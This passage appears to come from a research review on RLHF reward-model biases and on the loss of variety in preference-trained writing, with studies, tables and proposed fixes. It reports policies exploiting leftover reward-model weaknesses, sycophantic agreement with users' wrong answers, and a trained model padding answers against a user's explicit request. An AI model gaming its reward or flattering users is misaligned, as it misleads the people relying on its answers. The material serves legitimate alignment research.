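Two other biases remained. The five reward models preferred agreement with a user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time on questions they could otherwise get right. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this bias without side effects, such as making the models less likely to agree with users who were right. The reward models also gave slightly higher or lower scores to text that resembled particular language models' writing. These correlations averaged about 0.1 and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. When scoring prose, a reward model could therefore favor a familiar AI style regardless of quality.

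### When removing one bias strengthens another

Three of the same researchers also studied what happens when a policy is trained on a corrected reward. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues argue that training still pushes the policy to raise its score after one bias is removed, so the policy may exploit any other weaknesses in the reward model instead.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model using GRPO and a recent reward model. They subtracted λ points per 100 tokens from each reward, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting four times. The table compares training with no penalty (λ = 0) to training with the strongest penalty (λ = 8).

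| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty barely changed either, so the penalty was the cause. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, as did the model's tendency to give in to users who disagreed with it. A developer who checked only length and the multiple-choice score would have considered the correction a success.

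Hedging takes extra words, and reward models already tend to favour confident answers, so a length penalty and the reward model can both push a policy to drop its caveats. This explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy, which may also have happened because shorter responses left the model less room to work out an answer before giving it. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, and a weaker penalty or a different starting model might do less harm.

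The team also retested a correction published in 2025 by Huang and colleagues, who are not the team that reproduced the Reddit experiment. The correction estimates how reward varies with length across all responses and subtracts that trend. On AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the average size of the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, all four of the newer reward models now tended to score shorter text higher, and for three of them the correlation between reward and length was stronger than before.

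This can happen because prompts differ. Suppose a reward model gives high scores to essays and low scores to one-line replies. Length and reward rise together across the whole collection, even if the model gives the same score to a long and a short essay on the same topic. Subtracting the overall trend then penalises the longer essay. When the team used the corrected rewards for best-of-n, the length-controlled win rate fell for two reward models and rose for two others.

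Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of texts can reliably expose these failures. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test results, but a different starting model for the policy. The correction improves the text in two cases, though in one of them it also strengthens another bias. In the other two the text gets worse, and one of these also gains a new bias. Even knowing the true quality of every text in the fixed set wouldn't distinguish the cases, because the policy goes on to write different texts.

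As a remedy, they recommend applying the corrected reward to at least two starting models, through best-of-n or a short training run, and then measuring the quality, length, confidence and flattery of the resulting texts. None of the 30 papers on bias correction they surveyed, including *One Bias After Another*, reported enough to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another.

### Whether people preferred the corrected texts

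Very few of these experiments asked people to judge the responses. *ODIN*, the main exception, recruited eight college students to compare its policies with ones trained on an ordinary reward model plus a length penalty. The students saw responses to 60 general prompts in random order, and at least three students judged each pair. *ODIN* matched the policies at average lengths of roughly 220, 238 and 265 tokens so that neither side could win by writing more. The students preferred the *ODIN* policies at all three lengths, by the widest margin at the longest.

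With so few raters and prompts, the size of the preference is uncertain. The students also had instructions to value directness and brevity, and readers without those instructions might have chosen differently. The comparison still suggests that separating length from quality improved the content of the responses, because a difference in average length can't explain the result.

Park and colleagues used only GPT-4 to judge the models they trained. Fein, Lamparth and their colleagues relied on benchmarks and AI judges. LMArena's style control starts from human votes, but the voters saw the original responses, so its corrected ranks estimate how people would have voted on hypothetical texts. None of these studies tested whether readers prefer length-corrected fiction.

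## Loss of variety in preference-trained writing

Preference training usually makes a model's texts more alike. When models summarized Reddit posts, RLHF improved quality as judged by GPT-4, but an RLHF model's repeated summaries of one post differed much less than an SFT model's. In 2026, researchers followed one model through its training and found that its stories also lost variety at several stages. Win rates don't measure this loss because each comparison covers only one text from each model. Users will notice it when they ask for ten different ideas, but may never notice it if they only want a single good story.

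### Variety for one prompt and across prompts

If a model writes 16 stories in response to the same request, its diversity for one prompt is how much those stories differ. Diversity across prompts is how much its texts differ when each answers a different request. A model that wrote the same story every time it received a given request would have no diversity for one prompt, but its stories for different requests could still differ a lot. A model that ended every story with the hero learning a lesson, whatever the request, would have lost some of both kinds of diversity.

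Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, define both using a measure D that scores how varied a set of texts is:

diversity for one prompt = D(all outputs for that prompt), averaged over the prompts

diversity across prompts = D(one output from each prompt)

Several measures can serve as D:

- Word variety is the number of different words and short word sequences in the set, adjusted so that short texts aren't at a disadvantage.
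- Difference in meaning uses a model called Sentence-BERT, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The score is 1 minus the average similarity between texts. If three poems have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the average is 0.6 and the score is 0.4.
- Logical variety uses a model that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. A set scores higher if its texts contradict each other more often.
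- The Vendi score estimates how many really different texts a set contains. Sixteen identical texts score 1 and 16 completely unrelated ones score 16. If 15 are identical and one is unrelated to them, the score is only about 1.3.

### Summaries of one post became nearly identical

Kirk and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the Reddit posts and human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Best-of-16 won most often, followed by RLHF and then SFT, on both Reddit posts and news articles. To measure variety, they had the models write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1.

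The RLHF model's summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. The gap was much smaller when comparing summaries of different posts. The team repeated the experiment with OPT, an older family of Meta models, and the table shows the scores for the largest version they tested, which has 6.7 billion parameters.

| Measure | One post, SFT | One post, RLHF | Across posts, SFT | Across posts, RLHF |
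|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word variety | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Difference in meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Logical variety | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The RLHF model wrote nearly the same summary each time it was given the same post, but its summaries of different posts were about as varied as the SFT model's. The smaller OPT models lost some variety of meaning across posts, scoring 0.63 to 0.71 after RLHF compared with 0.73 or 0.74 after SFT. Kirk and colleagues take these drops, and a small one in the Llama model, as evidence of mode collapse across prompts, in which a model tends towards one kind of text whatever the input. Best-of-16 sampling with the Llama model used the same reward model, but its summaries were at least as varied across posts as the SFT model's in both words and meaning. The reward model alone can't explain the whole drop, so reinforcement learning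 must have added to it.

When the team tried stronger KL penalties, the summaries of each post became less varied and generally worse. Stronger penalties might have been expected to preserve variety, because the KL penalty keeps the policy near the SFT model.

The evidence that RLHF improved quality is weaker here than in the 2020 experiment. To check GPT-4's judgments, two people compared the Llama models' summaries of 25 Reddit posts and 25 news articles with the human references. The RLHF model won 48% of the comparisons on Reddit posts and the SFT model won 40%, but both won 30% on news articles. None of these differences is reliable with so few texts.

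Variety also matters little in summarisation, because someone who wants a post summarised needs only one summary. Kirk and colleagues looked for the same loss of variety in general instruction-following and found no meaningful difference between the models. They suspect their measures, which suit outputs of about a sentence, don't work well on longer ones.

### The stage where variety disappears

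In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after each training stage. It has two main versions: Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, but with different data. The researchers sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, removed Think's written reasoning, and measured how much the outputs for each prompt differed in meaning. The table shows how much of the base model's variety each stage removed or restored.

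| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

The Think and Instruct versions ended with about the same amount of variety. Almost all of Think's loss occurred during SFT, where it learned from reasoning written by only two other models, and DPO removed little more. Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think SFT model and recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety, probably because its examples came from more sources. DPO then removed much of that gain.

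Comparing a base model with a chatbot therefore doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. SFT doesn't always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports experiments in which models' output could be less or more varied than the text it was meant to match, and fine-tuning could correct both problems.

On a set of story prompts, the base model's 16 stories had a Vendi score, a measure of variety, of 6.9. The final Think and Instruct models scored about 2.6, yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Word variety in Think's stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while difference in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so a developer who counted only distinct words would have concluded that training had made the stories more varied.

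Karouzos and colleagues also tested models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, with no training on writing. On the story prompts, these models kept almost all of the base model's variety, but their stories were no better than the base model's, winning only about half of the comparisons.

### How training flattened one model's stories

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined what the lost variety consists of. They gave the openings of human-written stories to four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model: the base model and the models after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. They then compared each version's continuations with the originals.

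The study used 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker* (1945–2019), 230 by recruited writers responding to prompts, and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. The team cut each story after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its text and had each model write five continuations from every cut.

The first measurement was how evenly a story moves between topics. An embedding model turned each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the distance between one sentence and the next counted as a jump. The team then calculated

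unevenness = standard deviation of the jumps / average jump

A passage with jumps of 1, 1, 1 and 3 stays near one topic and then moves further away, and its unevenness is 0.58. Four jumps of 1.5 cover the same total distance but have an unevenness of 0.

Second, the team measured style, using another embedding model to represent how each continuation was written, largely independent of its content. They calculated how much style varied from story to story and how far the model's range of styles was from the human writers' range. The table gives the results for *The New Yorker*.

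| Version | Unevenness compared with human stories | Style variance (human = 1) | Distance from human style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −8.0% | 6.03 | 0.25 |
| After SFT | −15.1% | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| After DPO | −22.2% | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| After reinforcement learning | −22.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The final model's average jump between topics was slightly larger than the human writers', at 1.17 compared with 1.13, but its jumps varied less in size. It rarely stayed with one subject and then changed abruptly.

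SFT and DPO reduced unevenness by about the same amount. Nearly all of the fall in style variance came with SFT, but the prompt also changed at that step. The base model received only the opening of the story, while the later models received it with an instruction in a chat format, so some of the apparent effect of SFT may come from the instruction. Style variance also fell by about 40% between the SFT and DPO models, which received the same kind of prompt.

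DPO had a larger effect on diversity for one prompt. Among the five continuations of the same opening, variance fell to 0.83 of the base model's level after SFT and to about 0.4 after DPO. Differences between human authors can't explain this drop, because it is measured only among the model's own continuations. Those differences are a possible objection to the style results, since the human stories came from many authors and any single writer would probably vary less than a whole magazine does.

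The third measurement was emotion. A classifier gave each sentence one label, and the table shows the approximate share of sentences in three groups.

| | Human stories | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The base model's stories were far more heated than the human ones, and the final model's were calmer. Sadness and warmth changed little after SFT, so training didn't suppress every emotion.

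This pattern could be a sign of good editing, since an editor might also cut melodrama and smooth out an erratic style. Li, Zhu and colleagues reject that reading, partly on the grounds that the final model ended further from the human stories than the base model had been. Their figures don't support this. On conflict, the base model was 27 points above the human stories and the final model about 12 points below them. On surprise and curiosity, the gap narrowed from 12 to 8 points. The two models were about equally far off only on neutral sentences. Training moved the stories' emotional tone past the human level but left it closer to that level on most of these measures.

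Their other argument is stronger. Human stories from the three sources differed clearly in style, with *The New Yorker* far from the other two. On the measure of distance from human style, the largest gap between sources was 0.61 for the human stories and 0.01 for the final model's continuations. The model wrote in much the same way whether continuing literary fiction or an amateur story from a website. An editor improving each story on its own terms wouldn't erase the differences between them.

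The loss was also largest for *The New Yorker*. Conflict, surprise and curiosity together fell from about 41% of sentences in the human stories to 20% in the final model's continuations. The drop was only 6 or 7 points for the other two sources, mainly because those stories were already closer to the model's usual style.

The team also compared base and finished models in three other families, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. In all three, the finished models wrote less emotional stories with more even topic changes, but the loss of style variety was less consistent. Comparing only base and finished models can't show which training stage was responsible.

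No reader judged any of the stories. The drop in unevenness from about 0.105 to 0.081 may be too small for readers to notice, and general readers have liked AI-written stories as much as human ones in some blind tests. The embedding models were trained mostly on web text, which could exaggerate the distance to literary prose. The openings also constrain tone and subject, so a model writing a story without one might show a larger loss of variety.

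### Raters who prefer familiar text

One proposed cause is the taste of the people who supply the preferences. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call it typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process, so raters may favour the more conventional of two equally good texts. A reward model trained on their choices would then learn

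r(x, y) = true quality + α · log π₀(y | x)

where π₀ is the starting model, which gives conventional text a high probability, and α is the strength of the bias. The full formula also has a term that depends only on the prompt.

To test for the bias, the team took 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. The response that was more probable under a base model tended to get the higher rating for overall helpfulness. The team estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

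Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimal RLHF policy gives a simple result. Among texts of equal true quality, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to

π₀(y | x)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

and β is the KL coefficient. Any bias makes γ greater than 1, which favours texts that were already likely. Suppose a story has two equally good endings, and the starting model writes one 60% of the time and the other 40%. If γ is 2, the squares are 0.36 and 0.16, so after rescaling the endings have probabilities of 69% and 31%. If γ is 5, they have 88% and 12%. The raters never thought the first ending was better, only slightly more familiar.

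The strength of the effect in practice is less clear. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For a 100-token text, a weight of 0.57 on the per-token average is equivalent to a weight of only 0.0057 on the total. With β at 0.05, γ would be about 1.1, and the 60–40 split would become 61–39. A much smaller β would still produce strong sharpening.

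Pairs matched on correctness can also differ in quality. A more probable response may be clearer or better organised, and raters could reward those qualities instead of familiarity. HelpSteer mostly tests helpfulness, so it gives little direct evidence about stories, though lay readers' praise for fiction that flowed well fits the theory that raters reward familiarity. Results from small AI judges don't support the theory, since in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* post-training didn't increase their preference for predictable stories.

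Certain names and settings recur in AI fiction. According to Li, Zhu and colleagues, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) traced this repetition to preference data, not pretraining text.

### Pressure from the training objective

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that variety would shrink even if raters had no such bias, because of the objective that RLHF maximises. The optimal policy turns small gaps in reward into large gaps in probability, and a weaker KL penalty widens the gaps in probability further. If the starting model is equally likely to write two texts and the penalty's weight, β, is 0.001, which the paper calls common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better-scoring text about 10⁴³ times as likely. A reward model almost never gives two good stories exactly the same score, so even a random error in the scores could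 eliminate one of them.

Exactly equal rewards wouldn't restore variety either. The optimal policy then keeps the two texts in the same proportion as the starting model, so a good but unusual ending stays unusual. To become as likely as a common ending, the rarer one needs a reward that is higher by

β × log(probability of common ending / probability of rare ending)

If β is 0.05 and a common ending is ten times as likely as a rare one, the extra reward is about 0.12. GX-Chen and colleagues based a training method on this formula. It uses one good text as an anchor and adjusts the reward of every other text above a quality threshold, so that the optimal policy would produce all of these texts equally often.

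*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the goal of maximising average reward, which always favours putting more probability on the best-scoring outcome. On this account, the KL penalty only counteracts this tendency. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability, so that an outcome receives less reward as it becomes more common.

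Both explanations are compatible with typicality bias. Raters' taste for the familiar creates a small gap in reward between a conventional text and an unusual one, and the objective then magnifies it. If either explanation is right, a stronger KL penalty should eventually restore variety, because an extremely strong one would leave the SFT model unchanged. Kirk and colleagues instead found that a stronger penalty reduced variety at the settings they tried. Their training runs must therefore have differed from the ideal solution in some way that neither formula captures.

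### Counting only the good texts

Greater variety isn't worth much if it comes from bad writing. A model that outputs random words is extremely varied, and a base model's range may include stories that wander off or stop making sense. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore measured what they call effective semantic diversity. For two stories written for the same prompt, the score is

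quality of story 1 × quality of story 2 × (1 − similarity)

where an AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, rates quality and similarity from 0 to 1. The average over many pairs is the model's score. Suppose an SFT model's stories have a quality of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.2. A pair scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20. If a preference-trained model's stories have a quality of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.5, a pair scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32. The second model's stories are more alike, but its score is higher.

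The team tested Llama models and Tulu models, which other developers had built from Llama, on 100 story prompts with 32 outputs each. The table compares preference-trained models with SFT models from the same family. Differences are in standard deviations, and a value above 0.8 counts as large.

| Measure | Change from SFT to preference training |
|---|---|
| Quality | +2.36 |
| Variety, ignoring quality | −2.39 |
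| Variety, weighted by quality | +1.54 |
| Word variety | +1.48 |

The stories became more alike, as in the other studies, but their quality improved enough to raise the combined score. Someone who samples many stories and discards the bad ones may therefore get more usable variety from the preference-trained model.

That conclusion depends heavily on the formula. Quality counts twice in each pair, so raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 nearly doubles the score and could hide a loss of almost half the variety. The score also sets no minimum quality for stories, so it doesn't show how different the good ones are from one another. And if the judge favours the polished style that preference training produces, it will overstate the gain in quality.

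Shypula and colleagues separated the effects on quality and variety for computer programs, where running the code shows whether it works. Among working programs, the preference-trained models produced more duplicates than the SFT models. The preference-trained models still produced more distinct working programs overall, but only because far more of their programs worked. If stories follow the same pattern, preference training helps a user who mostly gets bad drafts, but hurts one who already gets good drafts and wants them to differ.

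Variety can also matter beyond a single user, because a collection of essays might be duller even if each essay is good. Shypula and colleagues cite Padmakumar and He, who found that essays people wrote with help from an RLHF-trained model were less varied than those written with help from a base model.

### Rewarding variety during training

Developers can add variety to the reward itself. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, introduced a method called DARLING, which works as follows:

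1. The policy writes eight responses to the same prompt.
2. A reward model scores the quality of each response.
3. A classifier trained on human judgements decides which responses say essentially the same thing.
4. Each response gets a diversity score, which is the share of the other responses that differ from it.
5. The method multiplies the quality score by the diversity score to get the reward.
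6. GRPO trains the policy on these rewards.

The paper illustrates the diversity score with four jokes about programming. Two rely on the double meaning of "bug", and the other two resemble neither these nor each other. Each "bug" joke differs from two of the other three, so it scores 2/3, while the other two jokes score 1. If a "bug" joke has a quality of 0.9 and one of the other two has 0.7, their rewards are 0.6 and 0.7, so the more original joke gets the higher reward despite its lower quality.

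Multiplying the two scores also limits the reward for difference alone, since a response with zero quality gets no reward however different it is. If the scores were added, the policy could concentrate on whichever was easier to raise.

The team trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. They compared DARLING with ordinary GRPO, which rewards only quality, and with DivPO, a version of DPO that uses the most unusual high-quality response as the preferred text and the least unusual response as the rejected one. The table shows AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, with GPT-4o as the judge, and an Elo-style creative-writing score, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge. The last column is the average number of meaningfully different responses per prompt.

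| Method | Win rate | Creative writing | Different responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| GRPO, quality only | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 639 | 4.34 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |

Training for quality alone removed more than half of the variety. DivPO kept most of it but lost 5 points of win rate and nearly all of the small gain in creative writing. On these tests, DARLING had slightly more variety than the starting model and the highest quality scores. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that trying more kinds of response during training helped the model find better ones. DARLING also beat GRPO on the larger Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, with a win rate of 80.4% compared with 73.3% and 4.26 different responses compared with 2.31.

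One of the paper's examples shows a drawback that these scores don't measure. A user who wants a leather wallet asks for a single shop to try first and adds that they don't need to hear the reasoning. The 70B model originally answers "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING training, it suggests Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, but it explains each choice at length despite the user's request. Adding explanations may be one way the model learned to vary its answers.

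*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MoDA, a newer method with more protection against this kind of exploitation. During training, the prompt assigns the model one of several numbered roles without describing what the role should do. A response earns a diversity reward for differing from the most similar response produced under any other role, but only if its quality passes a threshold based on the original model's answers to the same prompt. MoDA also penalizes excessive length and switching languages, which would otherwise be an easy way to look different.

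When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, a Qwen3-8B model trained this way named 40 different shades, up from 18 before training. Its average score on general tests was also 7 points higher than a DivPO model's. Without the role number, the model behaves as it ordinarily does, so a user can ask for variety only when it is useful.

A simpler approach needs no training. Zhang and colleagues asked finished models for five responses at once, along with the probability of each. In creative writing, this gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one response at a time. Asking for the probabilities may add little, because *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the technique did about as well as asking for many answers at once.

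Prompting can also recover only what a model can still produce. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to favour one side of everyday value questions, such as individual choice over loyalty to a group. As training continued, the models chose that side more often by default and became worse at answering from the other side when told to. With RLHF and DPO, a weaker KL penalty made this decline larger. In most failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Further training on only that identification task restored much of the ability to answer from the other side and left the default mostly unchanged. The experiments concerned values and used mainly multiple-choice questions, but a model trained heavily towards one prose style might similarly become harder to steer towards others.
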